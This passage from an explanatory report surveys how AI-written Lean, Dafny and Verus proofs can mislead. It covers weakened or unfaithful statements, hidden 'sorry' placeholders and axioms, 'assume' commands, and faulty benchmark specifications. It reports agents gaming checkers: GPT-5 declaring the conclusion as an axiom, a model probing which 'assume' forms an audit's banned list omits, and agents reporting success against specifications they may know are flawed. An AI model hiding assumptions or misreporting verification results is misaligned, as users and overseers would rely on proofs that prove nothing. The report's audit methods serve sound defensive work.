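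To measure semantic correctness, an AI judge checked whether the Lean statement implies the textbook statement, and whether the textbook statement implies the Lean one. The judge labeled the Lean statement "faithful" if both implications held, "stronger" (which is acceptable) if only the Lean statement implied the textbook's, and "different" if the Lean statement didn't imply the textbook's. The "different" group contains weaker statements as well as those with another meaning altogether.

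| System | Statements judged | Faithful | Stronger | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 95 | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 73% | 2% | 25% |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 82% | 1% | 18% |

In a second test, one model translated the Lean back into English without seeing the book, and another compared the two English versions. The shares of "different" statements were almost the same as in the first test, at 40, 26 and 19%. OpenMath had the highest share even though its files contained no placeholders or added axioms. Meek and colleagues suspect this is because Mathlib covers little numerical analysis, so the agent had to build much of the theory itself.

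The 25% figure for M2F mostly measures how often its Lean didn't match its own description of the theorem, because the English text came from M2F and not the textbook for all but 30 statements. The OpenMath figure is probably too high. Two of the researchers checked 20 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all ten "acceptable" ones but only eight of the ten "different" ones. If that rate held for the rest, about a third of OpenMath's statements would be unfaithful.

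The eight confirmed cases fell into three patterns, though Meek and colleagues didn't measure how often each occurs across the whole book. Most commonly, the agent left out part of the original statement. Definition 312A, for example, introduces three quantities through four linked equations, but the Lean version defines only one of the three. In other cases the agent added hypotheses that aren't in the book, such as a bound on the size of a matrix in Theorem 514A. In the third pattern, the agent proved special cases instead of the general theorem. Theorem 550A covers n × n matrices for every n, but the agent proved seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7, leaving every larger size unproved.

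### The Navier–Stokes lemmas

A weakened lemma doesn't always undermine the theorem built on it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", together with a version in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds lemmas that don't match.

One lemma concerns an equation with a given function F on one side and a solution, N⁻¹F, to be found. It bounds the size of the solution by the size of F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest value that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. Then

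- the paper states that ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,
- the closest Lean theorem gives ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅,

where C and K are constants that may depend on m. Since ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ can't exceed ‖F‖ₘ₊₅, the paper's bound implies the Lean bound but not the other way round, so the Lean version is weaker by one derivative. The difference comes from the proofs. Each adds up infinitely many terms, one for each frequency k, and needs them to shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. The paper uses terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, while the Lean proof uses a fourth power, which costs an extra derivative. A second bound, on the effect of pressure, differs in form, and Bastounis and colleagues found the two versions hard to compare.

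None of this threatens the main theorem, because the kernel checked that the lemmas, as written in Lean, are enough to prove it. For the same reason, ProofVMM doesn't require auditors to compare finished helper lemmas with a source. If the obligation was to prove that blow-up occurs, the weaker lemma is just a different way to prove it. But OpenAI described the Lean files as formalizations of the results in its paper, and a reader could easily conclude that Lean had checked the paper's argument. Bastounis and colleagues say only that the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the argument is right, not that the argument is wrong.

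That excuse doesn't apply to a textbook, because each of its theorems has to be formalized in its own right. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users on a library that Meta announced in spring 2026 as a translation of 26 textbooks. Jack McCarthy looked at one book, for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalized, and could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error. This is one person's judgment of one book, but Meta had mostly relied on other AI systems to check whether the formal statements had the right meaning.

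### Asking an agent to remove its hypotheses

An added hypothesis can mean that the agent could not find a proof, or that the original theorem is false. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a blog post from the University of Washington's programming languages group (UW PLSE), describes a case in which both possibilities came up. Its writer had submitted a paper with eight theorems about rounding numbers in computers. Several dealt with double rounding, where a number is rounded to an intermediate format and then to its final one. (Rounding 2.46 to one decimal place gives 2.5, which then rounds up to 3, but rounding 2.46 directly gives 2.) The writer gave the paper to Claude Opus 4.7 and asked it to formalize the definitions and theorems in Lean, with proofs.

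The work seemed almost finished when the writer noticed that some theorems had hypotheses that weren't in the paper, and asked the agent to remove them. The agent first tried to derive the extra hypotheses from the original ones. It got stuck several times, went back to its last working version and asked whether it should continue. Eventually it produced a counterexample instead of a proof. The paper's definition of "rounding to odd", one of its rounding rules, didn't settle certain corner cases, and under the agent's reading of them the lemma was false. The writer completed the definition and excluded one number format.

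A second counterexample followed, for formats with only one digit of precision. That theorem did need another hypothesis, but a weaker one than the agent had added. After about half a working day, the agent had proved four of the eight theorems as written and a fifth after a slight change. Two still had extra hypotheses, and one had no proof. The agent needed nearly two working days and more than 5,000 lines of Lean to finish all eight.

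The writer made progress by reading the statements and asking about each condition that wasn't in the paper, using the kernel no more than the agent already had. Each question is useful because the answer is either a proof of the stronger theorem or a flaw in the original. But asking it takes someone who knows what the theorem should say, and answering it can be slow, since an agent may go a long time without finding a proof or a counterexample.

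### Conditional and partial theorems

Weaker theorems can still be worth proving. Number theorists spent decades proving results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", which were useful because everyone who used them could see what they depended on. When Levent Alpöge announced a Lean proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, which Mickus and Petkevičius discuss, those results no longer needed their condition.

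In ProofVMM, a proof of "if H, then C" counts as faithful when the source claim has exactly that form. If the source assumes that a function is convex and the agent assumes, without saying so, that it is strongly convex, which is a more demanding condition, the faithfulness score drops to 0. A special case can score up to 2 if the auditor records what is missing. The scores for special cases are a convention, and Mickus and Petkevičius checked that lowering them to 1 would not change the number of missions at full scope.

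The label has to be where the user will see it, and the original obligation has to stay open. *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing research mathematics, includes this in its instructions to agents. If an agent narrows a statement until it can prove it, the instructions describe the result as "worth much less, even with a flawless proof". They also tell the agent to write the full statement first, with a placeholder for the proof, and to be suspicious if Lean's automatic tactics then prove a real theorem on their own, because the statement is probably missing something.

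Lu and colleagues' agents followed a similar rule once reviewers started looking for drift. In one case, an agent had proved a theorem by assuming three bounds that weren't in the source paper. The repair kept that proof as a conditional lemma, restored the paper's theorem with a placeholder, and listed the missing step as a new task, which a later session completed. Another conditional lemma was named "selfImprovement_assumingFinalFields" so anyone using it would have to type the warning.

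Even Lu and colleagues' final theorem is weaker than the published one. It requires k ≥ 400md instead of k ≥ md, and it adds the condition k > 0, where m is the number of variables in a polynomial, d limits its degree, and k is a sampling parameter. The published proof needs the larger factor at one of its later steps. The added condition is needed because when d = 0, the published theorem allows k = 0, which makes the permitted error zero and the theorem false. Lu and colleagues show the two versions side by side with a comment at each changed condition, and one of the original paper's authors checked the new statement.

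## Hiding assumptions

An agent can leave the user's statement unchanged and still not prove it, by assuming part of the proof elsewhere. Premise 2 is then false. Anyone who reads the statement can see an added hypothesis, because it is part of the statement. But if the agent declares an axiom, 400 lines above the sorting theorem, that insertion preserves order, the theorem keeps the user's exact wording, and comparing it with the original doesn't reveal the axiom.

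### Where an assumption can sit

The simplest way to hide an assumption is to leave the placeholder "sorry" in the proof of a helper lemma. The main theorem's proof cites that lemma and has no gap of its own. Lean's editor puts blue double check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, and according to the Lean Language Reference, the marks appear even if a lemma the theorem relies on still contains "sorry". An agent can also avoid the word "sorry" by declaring the lemma as an axiom. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 sometimes declared the conclusion itself as an axiom.

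Assumptions can also be hidden in declarations earlier in the file. Lean lets authors state variables and conditions once, before a group of theorems, and can attach them to the theorems that follow. If those conditions contradict each other, the theorems are worthless. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, mentions "inconsistent variables put before the theorem" as a simple way for an AI system to make a proof look believable. Lean adds these conditions to the theorem's full statement as hypotheses, but they don't appear in the lines where the author wrote the theorem.

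Imports can also bring in assumptions, since a file can use every axiom in the files it imports. Rute (2025), in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, asked how Mathlib guards against stray axioms. Yury Kudryashov answered in May 2025 that, as far as he knew, it had no automatic check for them. It relied on Lean's warning about "sorry" and on reviewers, who would reject any contribution that declared an axiom. This is reasonable for a library with careful reviewers, but files that an agent writes and then imports may have no reviewer.

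Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus offer a more direct route, with commands that make the verifier take a fact as given.

### Why one contradiction is enough

Every claim follows from a contradiction. Suppose a file includes both P and not-P as assumptions, and let Q be any claim, such as "a function that always returns the empty list sorts correctly." Since P holds, "P or Q" holds. But not-P rules out P, so Q holds.

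Contradictions can be hard to spot. The Lean Language Reference gives an example about functions that work on lists of any type. A plausible axiom says that it makes no difference whether you apply such a function first and then change each item, or change each item first and then apply the function. Reversing a list has this property, and so does dropping its first item. But Lean's standard axioms allow a function that returns the empty list when the items are natural numbers and otherwise leaves the list alone. Take a list with one item that is not a number, and change that item to 42:

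- Changing the item first gives [42], which the function turns into [ ].
- Applying the function first leaves the list alone, and changing the item then gives [42].

The axiom therefore implies that [ ] = [42], from which an agent could prove anything. An auditor who judged the axiom by how sensible it sounds would probably have accepted it. It is safer to reject every axiom that nobody has approved in advance.

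### Listing the axioms

Lean makes this easy, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Lean notes the axioms that the theorem's own proof uses, then does the same for each lemma and definition it cites, then for whatever those cite, until nothing is left to follow. Write A(T) for the axioms that T uses directly, L₁, …, Lₖ for the results it cites, and D(T) for the complete list. Then

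D(T) = A(T) ∪ D(L₁) ∪ … ∪ D(Lₖ),

and the auditor accepts T only if everything in D(T) belongs to a permitted set. That set normally contains Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext`: if two propositions each imply the other, they are equal, so one can replace the other.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one element, this axiom supplies one, without saying which.
- `Quot.sound`: when a construction groups related items together, related items become equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

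The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* page requires a claimed proof to depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The proof is incomplete if its list of axioms includes `sorryAx`, the axiom behind every placeholder, or an axiom the author added.

A theorem's list of axioms has to describe the current file. In the system behind *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026), Lean sometimes reused compiled output from an earlier version and reported that version's axioms, so the evaluating agent is instructed to delete the compiled files first. Library updates can also change the list, and the Lean manual shows how to make a project fail to build when that happens. Lu and colleagues wrote 68 assertions into their project that a result uses only standard axioms, and another 228 that a result contains no unproved step.

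### Three lemmas and a gap

Suppose an agent proves the sorting theorem from three lemmas:

- Lemma 1: inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list in order.
- Lemma 2: inserting a number adds exactly one copy of it and removes nothing.
- Lemma 3: the sorting function always returns an ordered list.

The agent never managed to prove Lemma 1 and left a placeholder there. Lean would give lists like these:

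| Result | Cites | "sorry" in its own proof | Axioms listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1 | nothing | yes | `sorryAx` |
| Lemma 2 | nothing | no | `propext` |
| Lemma 3 | Lemma 1 | no | `propext`, `sorryAx` |
| Main theorem | Lemmas 2 and 3 | no | `propext`, `sorryAx` |

The main theorem looks complete because it has its check marks and neither its own proof nor the two lemmas it cites contain a placeholder. Its proof closure would score 2 out of 4 under Mickus and Petkevičius's scheme. The gap shows up in the axiom list, where `sorryAx` remains after the auditor crosses off the permitted `propext`.

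The axiom list doesn't show where the gap is, but the auditor can find it by listing the axioms of each cited lemma in turn. Lemma 2's list has no placeholder. A placeholder does appear in the list for Lemma 3, but that lemma's own proof contains none, so the gap must be in Lemma 1. An unfinished lemma that the main theorem never uses would not affect the theorem's list, so authors can keep drafts in the same project.

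If the agent replaces the placeholder with an axiom called `insertion_preserves_order`, that name appears in the list instead of `sorryAx` and the proof still fails the audit. But if the agent turns Lemma 1 into a hypothesis of the main theorem, the list shrinks to `propext` and the proof passes. The list leaves out hypotheses, even false ones, because they are not axioms. It leaves out contradictory conditions from earlier in the file for the same reason. To catch either, someone has to compare the theorem's full statement, including anything Lean added to it, with the one the user set.

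### Proof by running compiled code

Some theorems are just calculations, such as the claim that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The kernel can do these calculations using its own rules, but it takes too long on large ones. A tactic called `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and records the answer as a new axiom, which the kernel accepts without checking.

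Anyone who uses such a proof has to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as its small kernel, along with any faster code that libraries substitute for the standard definitions. If the compiled code and the kernel would give different answers, the axiom can be false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known bugs of this kind have produced proofs of false statements. Independent checkers can't help, because they have no access to the compiler.

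The list of axioms does at least show when a proof uses compiled code. Older versions of Lean recorded this under one catch-all axiom, but since version 4.29 this tactic has created a separate axiom for each calculation, so an auditor can read exactly what the proof assumes.

*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an analysis of a trading card game in Lean, openly relies on compiled code for 145 of its 2,627 theorems, including all its calculations of equilibria. It does this because the kernel could not do the matrix arithmetic efficiently enough. The paper acknowledges that one compiler bug could invalidate all 145. It adds that nobody has reported such a bug, but the bugs that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe make that less reassuring.

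Auditors differ on whether to permit `native_decide`. The Lean manual describes compiled code as generally trustworthy inside well-vetted tactics. *ProofEvolve* (2026) rejects any proof that uses `native_decide`. The risk depends largely on who wrote the proof, since an agent under pressure to get a proof accepted has a reason to look for calculations that the compiler gets wrong.

### The ProofGate audit

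Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, applied both standards to proofs that the developers of AI provers had released. Their audit has four checks:

- the list of axioms,
- a scan for banned tactics,
- a probe that uses negations and counterexamples, as a guard against vacuous problems (those whose hypotheses can never all hold),
- a score for how well each formal statement matches the informal problem.

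One audit listed the axioms used in 635 proofs of competition problems from the miniF2F benchmark. Of its two sets of permitted axioms, only the looser one included trust in the compiler.

| Prover | Proofs | Passed the looser set | Passed the stricter set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 197 | 197 | 186 |

The eleven Kimina proofs that failed the stricter test were exactly those that used `native_decide`. No proof depended on a placeholder or an axiom its prover had made up.

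This is good evidence about the released files, but developers choose what to release. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, listed the axioms of every proof that compiled in their own runs of three provers. On miniF2F they found no hidden placeholders either. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the check reduced one DeepSeek model's apparent solutions from 44 to 25, because a fault in Lean's software had let placeholders through without reporting them.

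ProofGate's clean result also doesn't show whether the statements were faithful. The matching score flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items in miniF2F's test portion as misaligned. The score comes from a language model that measures how similar two texts are, so a single flag is weak evidence. The overall rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate expert annotators found in another project, ReForm, but the two methods could still disagree about which items are wrong. The statements came with the benchmark, so an unfaithful one is a fault in the proof obligation rather than cheating by the prover.

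For a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, the audit found that the files released as its miniF2F proofs were the benchmark's statements with "sorry" in place of each proof. The system may well have proved them, but the released files contain no proofs for outsiders to check.

### "Assume" in Dafny and Verus

In Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, the command `assume(P)` makes the verifier treat P as true from that point on. A separate marker makes it accept what a function promises without checking the function's code. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* explains that such commands exist because verifying every line is often impossible, and that the program's correctness then depends on the assumptions as well as the verification. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) names hardware, outside libraries and the program's environment as appropriate subjects for assumptions.

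The same commands can make the result worthless when they are used inside a proof. If an agent assumes something false, every later claim follows from it, and Verus still reports zero errors. The guide to Verus warns that language models often do this when a proof is difficult.

People also use "assume" honestly, as a placeholder. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes a first attempt at verifying a linked list, with nine assumptions that every item can still be reached after a change. The paper openly reports these assumptions, and the later work aims to use as few as possible.

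Strelbytska and colleagues accept an agent's proof only if it passes two automatic checks. One confirms that the agent has not changed the task. The other rejects any assumption command in the agent's file that was not already in the task file. This second check serves roughly the same purpose in Verus as a set of permitted axioms does in Lean.

A list of forbidden phrases is a weaker defence than rejecting everything outside a permitted set, because a model can look for a phrase the list omits. In a training run that Ma and colleagues reproduce, an audit rejected a Dafny program because it contained "assume false". The model then wrote in its reasoning that the list didn't explicitly mention an ordinary "assume", and drafted a line with one, though it also expressed doubt that this was sound.

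Sometimes the assumption comes from the way people set up the task. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny and puts examples of correct behaviour in "expect" statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and tests them only when the program runs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that defines what the result must be. For those, Dafny had proved lesser facts, such as that the program eventually stops. The model had followed its instructions, so this wasn't cheating, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that 99.1% of the programs had been proved correct.

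### Taking a published theorem as an axiom

A new proof may depend on an earlier theorem that is too hard to formalize. The proof could assume that theorem, and only that theorem, as an axiom. Mathematicians cite published theorems on paper all the time, and the kernel would still check everything new in the argument. Rute would not rule out such an axiom, but he warns that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

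The risk is greater in Lean than on paper, however, because someone has to translate the published theorem, and no proof tests the translation. For example, the faulty extreme value theorem described earlier omits the requirement that the set be nonempty. The kernel would reject any proof of it but accepts it as an axiom. Applied to the empty set, the axiom implies that the empty set contains a point where the function reaches its maximum. This is a contradiction, from which any theorem can be proved. The agent may have cited a true theorem in good faith and never noticed the mistake in the translation.

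The agent could instead make the published theorem a hypothesis and prove "if H, then C". The reader must trust the theorem just as much, but can see the assumption in the statement. The assumption no longer appears in the list of axioms, so an auditor who checked only that list would miss it.

When a proof of C assumes a published theorem H, the headline claim should say so. "C, assuming the published theorem H" is accurate, whereas "C, verified in Lean" hides the assumption. Even with an accurate headline, the proof remains incomplete unless the user had agreed to assume H.

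That agreement should come before the work starts, so that the agent can't add to the permitted set when it gets stuck. The evaluator in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* exempts a declared class of "oracle" axioms and rejects any other axiom that was not in the previous version of the proof. For benchmarks, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the stricter rule of allowing no axioms in the problem files or their imports, because a single contradictory axiom would make every problem that uses it provable, even if the statement is false.

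## When the obligation itself is faulty

Even if an agent proves exactly the statement it received, with no hidden assumptions, the result can be useless because the person or program that wrote the statement made a mistake. Premise 3 is then false. In the sorting task, suppose the user types < instead of ≤ in the order condition, so that the output must satisfy y₁ < y₂ < … < yₙ. No program can meet this specification, because the input [2, 2] requires an output with two 2s, and 2 < 2 is false. If the user instead leaves out "same items", a program that always returns the empty list passes. An impossible obligation mostly wastes time, but one that is too easy does more harm because the checker accepts the result and nobody has a reason to look again.

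### Missing conditions, vacuous statements and odd conventions

Often the writer simply forgets a condition. A competition problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems in Lean, once had this fault:

- Intended: any 997 different points in a plane have at least 1,991 midpoints.
- Written: any 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 midpoints.

If all 997 points coincide, they have only one midpoint, so the written version is false. *MathlibLemma* (2026) covers small lemmas that AI models wrote for Lean. An audit found 31 invalid statements, 25 of them invalid because of missing conditions or details.

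A *vacuous* statement is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold:

- Hypotheses: x is an integer, x < 0 and x > 0.
- Conclusion: x is prime.

Lean accepts a proof of this, since anything follows from a contradiction. Real cases are harder to spot. Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. To express "minimal", the Lean version required that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and a model "solved" the problem without proving anything about words.

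Comparing a statement with its source doesn't always reveal that its hypotheses contradict each other. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) describe a Lean statement about special functions that AI reviewers judged faithful although two of its hypotheses were incompatible. They now use a mechanical check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and recompiles the proof. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory.

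Lean's conventions can also surprise newcomers. The natural numbers include no negatives, so in Lean their subtraction stops at 0, and 2 − 3 = 0:

- On paper: (2 − 3) + 3 = 2.
- In Lean, with natural numbers: (2 − 3) + 3 = 3.

The convention that division by zero gives 0, mentioned earlier, breaks another familiar rule:

- On paper: if a/b = 0, then a = 0.
- In Lean: 5/0 = 0, but 5 is not 0.

Neither convention makes the logic unsound. As a contributor to the Rocq forum thread *Division and Mod by 0* explains, the proof assistant applies the extended definition consistently. Errors arise when someone writes a statement with the ordinary meaning in mind. One exercise asks when t² − 12t + 180 equals 160, for t from 1 to 6. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. With natural numbers in Lean, however, 4 − 24 is 0, so the total is 180 and t = 2 is no longer a solution.

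### Faults in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in 13 variants of five widely used benchmarks, including copies and corrected versions. The variants contain 10,318 problems, many of which appear in several variants. The table shows one variant of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Findings with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
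| miniF2F (one of seven variants) | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Most of their automatic checkers look for a risky expression and then try to prove it safe. For a/b, the checker runs Lean's tactics to derive b ≠ 0 from the hypotheses. This works if 0 < b is among them. If the derivation fails, the checker reports a finding. Another checker tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, to find a case where the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. A separate check for vacuous theorems tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

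Across all 13 variants, the checkers produced 4,833 findings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction. These warnings mean only that Lean's tactics didn't find a proof of safety, so the expression may still be harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 were real problems.

For 398 findings, the paper reports a machine-checked certificate that the statement is unprovable or vacuous, or that the file contains an unsound axiom. (One passage gives 399, but the figures for the variants add up to 398.) Seventy-nine are counterexamples. Half of the total, 199, are axioms in ProverBench's files, and these deserve less weight because Lean can confirm that an axiom is present but not that it is false. The paper's example of an unsound axiom, that if a > −1, then −a/(1 + a) > −1, is true, as multiplying both sides by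 the positive number 1 + a shows. An axiom like this is still a fault in a benchmark, because a solver can cite it instead of proving it.

The paper sorts faults into three categories. *Fidelity issues* are differences in meaning between the problem and its Lean version: missing content, mistranslated content, a wrong domain or definition, or a Lean convention that changes the result. The boundaries between these types are loose. For example, a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires a proof of an inequality and the cases of equality, but the Lean version omits the second part. The paper lists such omissions under missing content in one place and under mistranslation in another. *Evaluation loopholes* arise in how an evaluation accepts proofs, so they concern premises 2 and 5. *Maintenance issues* include statements that stop compiling or change meaning as Lean's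 library develops, and competing copies of one benchmark with different corrections.

The maintenance category also covers mistakes in the source problem, which translation can't fix. A ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this makes x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but the left side is then 28 and the right side is 40. The source had swapped x and u. With the correct formula, u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, n = 1 gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides are 16.

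Even careful auditors misjudge some statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a ProofNet exercise on linear maps for omitting the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which they consider essential. The theorem is true for every vector space, given the axiom of choice, so the omission only made it more general.

The automatic checkers also miss most errors of meaning. They certified five faults in ProofNet, but 204 of 367 ProofNet translations are incorrect according to labels that Mei and Douglas took from another audit. AI reviewers can look for these errors, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the faults, but 70% of its alarms were wrong.

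Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two small provers had solved none of them before the corrections; afterward, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In ProofNet, some faults had made problems easier, and scores fell on a version with those statements repaired. If a benchmark contains both kinds of fault, the average score could be roughly right even though the results on many individual problems are wrong.

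### The CLEVER benchmark

Specifications for programs go wrong in similar ways. CLEVER is a set of 161 short programming tasks in Lean. For each task, an agent turns an English description into a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one task from start to finish.

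Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, re-examined the benchmark with agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The Claude agent completed 59 tasks. This is only roughly comparable with the original result, because the earlier systems used older models and different tools and had only 600 seconds per task.

Much of the remaining difficulty came from the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Fifteen references used "and" where they needed "if … then". This changes "if the input is valid, the output is correct" to "the input is valid and the output is correct", which no program can satisfy on an invalid input. Twelve references lacked brackets, so Lean grouped the conditions wrongly. One specification for encrypting text described decrypting it.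 Four tasks were infeasible for other reasons, including one that required a proof of the Collatz conjecture, which is an open problem.

Even when the reference is sound, a specification may fail to match it because the English description allows several readings. One task asks for a root of a polynomial. The reference accepts an approximate root, but every specification the agents wrote required an exact one, since neither the description nor its examples mentioned approximation. Sosso and colleagues found 13 tasks with this kind of mismatch. They then asked Claude to write every admissible reading of 105 tasks that it had not yet matched under its improved instructions. It produced 290 specifications, and 15 of them matched a reference.

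Matching can also succeed for a bad reason. Write P(f, x) if program f behaves correctly on input x under one specification, and Q(f, x) for the other. CLEVER requires a proof that, for every program f,

(P(f, x) for all x) ↔ (Q(f, x) for all x).

If no program can meet either specification, both sides of the equivalence are false for every f, so it holds. By this test, the sorting specification with < is equivalent to one that requires every output to be both empty and nonempty. Two of Claude's accepted matches were vacuous in this way. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that demonstrably meets each one.

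They also counted how often an agent wrote a defensible specification and then a program that provably met it, whether or not the specification matched the reference. Claude did this on 151 tasks. That figure is probably closer than 59 to what the agent can do. The researchers inspected the agent's arguments, but the figure still depends on the agent's own judgement of which readings are defensible.

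### Two faults in a verified zlib

A specification can be correct and still leave out part of the program. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This theorem would also hold for two functions that only copy their input, so any guarantee about the file format must come from other theorems.

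The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the library by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Its writer removed the theorems and documentation, so that the Claude agent doing the testing wouldn't know the code was verified, and let it run overnight. After about 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but two faults outside it:

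- The part that reads archive files trusted the size given in a file's header. A tiny file that claimed to be enormous made the program request more memory than the machine had and crash. This was a missing specification, since no theorem covered that part.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, miscalculated how much memory to reserve for extremely large requests and could write past the end of the reserved space. This was a fault in the *trusted base*, the software that a proof about a program takes for granted.

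The second fault belongs to premise 5 rather than premise 3. The April release notes for Lean (2026) list a fix for it. A better specification could have exposed the first fault, but only if someone had thought to write one for the archive reader.

Tests can also expose an error in the specification itself. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an encryption routine that AI agents wrote and verified. The routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. It passed every proof check and the tests for that version, and only the tests for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

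### Noticing a fault and saying nothing

Suppose a user asks for a sorting function, and the agent notices that the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. If the agent submits a correct insertion sort, the user loses nothing, though a warning about the missing requirement would help. If it submits a function that always returns the empty list and reports success, the function meets every requirement in the specification, and it is less clear whether the agent has cheated.

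Reporting success here is cheating, because the user asked in plain words for a sort and the report invites them to believe they have one, when the agent knows its function doesn't sort. This is so even though the user chose the specification, and people write precise obligations so that nobody has to guess at intentions. In a contest where only the kernel's check counts, everyone may accept that the written statement is the whole task. Proving a statement as written is also honest if the user supplies only the formal statement, with no sign of what it is for.

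Unlike other shortcuts, proving a faulty obligation is cheating only if the agent noticed the fault, because an agent that overlooks it has done what the user wrote. It is hard to tell whether an agent noticed a fault it didn't report. CLEVER's agents could end a task by reporting an issue, yet the three systems certified programs against 34, 33 and 24 faulty references. Claude certified programs against 13 of the 17 references whose faults made them weaker, compared with 21 of the other 64. These results don't establish that the agents concealed faults, because the instructions reserved the report for faults that made the task impossible, so an agent that had completed its proof had no option to report that the specification was wrong.

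An agent can also read a fault without noticing it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), models reviewed a proof with one defective step. Those that approved it restated the step correctly, adding the condition from the usual argument, and did not mention the change. They may have recognized a familiar proof instead of checking the one they were given.

### Auditing the obligation first

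The user gets a useless result whether or not the agent noticed the fault, so obligations need an audit before the work starts. For the sorting task, two examples expose both faults from the start of this section. The specification should accept [2, 2] as the output for [2, 2], but the version with < rejects it. It should reject the empty list as the output for [3, 1, 2], but the version without "same items" accepts it. Checking these examples takes a minute and requires no proof.

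Expert authors need such audits too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 research papers into Lean by hand, and manually reviewed each translation. Before release, they had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra look for errors by testing special cases and trying to find short proofs or disproofs of the statements. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven more, they found that the published theorem itself was false because it lacked a condition, usually a trivial one. The researchers checked the findings and fixed the errors before any prover attempted the theorems.

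AI review does not always catch false statements. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of machine learning, three false statements survived several rounds of review by the agent trying to prove them. The agent kept proposing bigger rewrites of the proofs until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that a person review every statement before proof attempts begin, and that a statement be reviewed again if nobody can remove a placeholder from its proof.

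Some faults become apparent only during the work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a Lean version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that was weaker than he intended, which nobody noticed until an AI system found a trivial proof. Agents therefore need a way to report a fault, and users need a way to check the report, since an agent could also call a statement false to avoid proving it. *Maestro* (2026), a system for developing proofs, accepts a claim that a statement is false only with a machine-checked disproof. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, similarly accepts a machine-checked proof that no program can meet a specification.

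In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents that got stuck on a specification had to explain why they couldn't derive the goal and why it was still true of the program, then propose a correction. They never edited the specification themselves. In one report, an agent identified a condition missing from the description of the decoder's state. The specification's owner accepted the correction, and the proof then succeeded.

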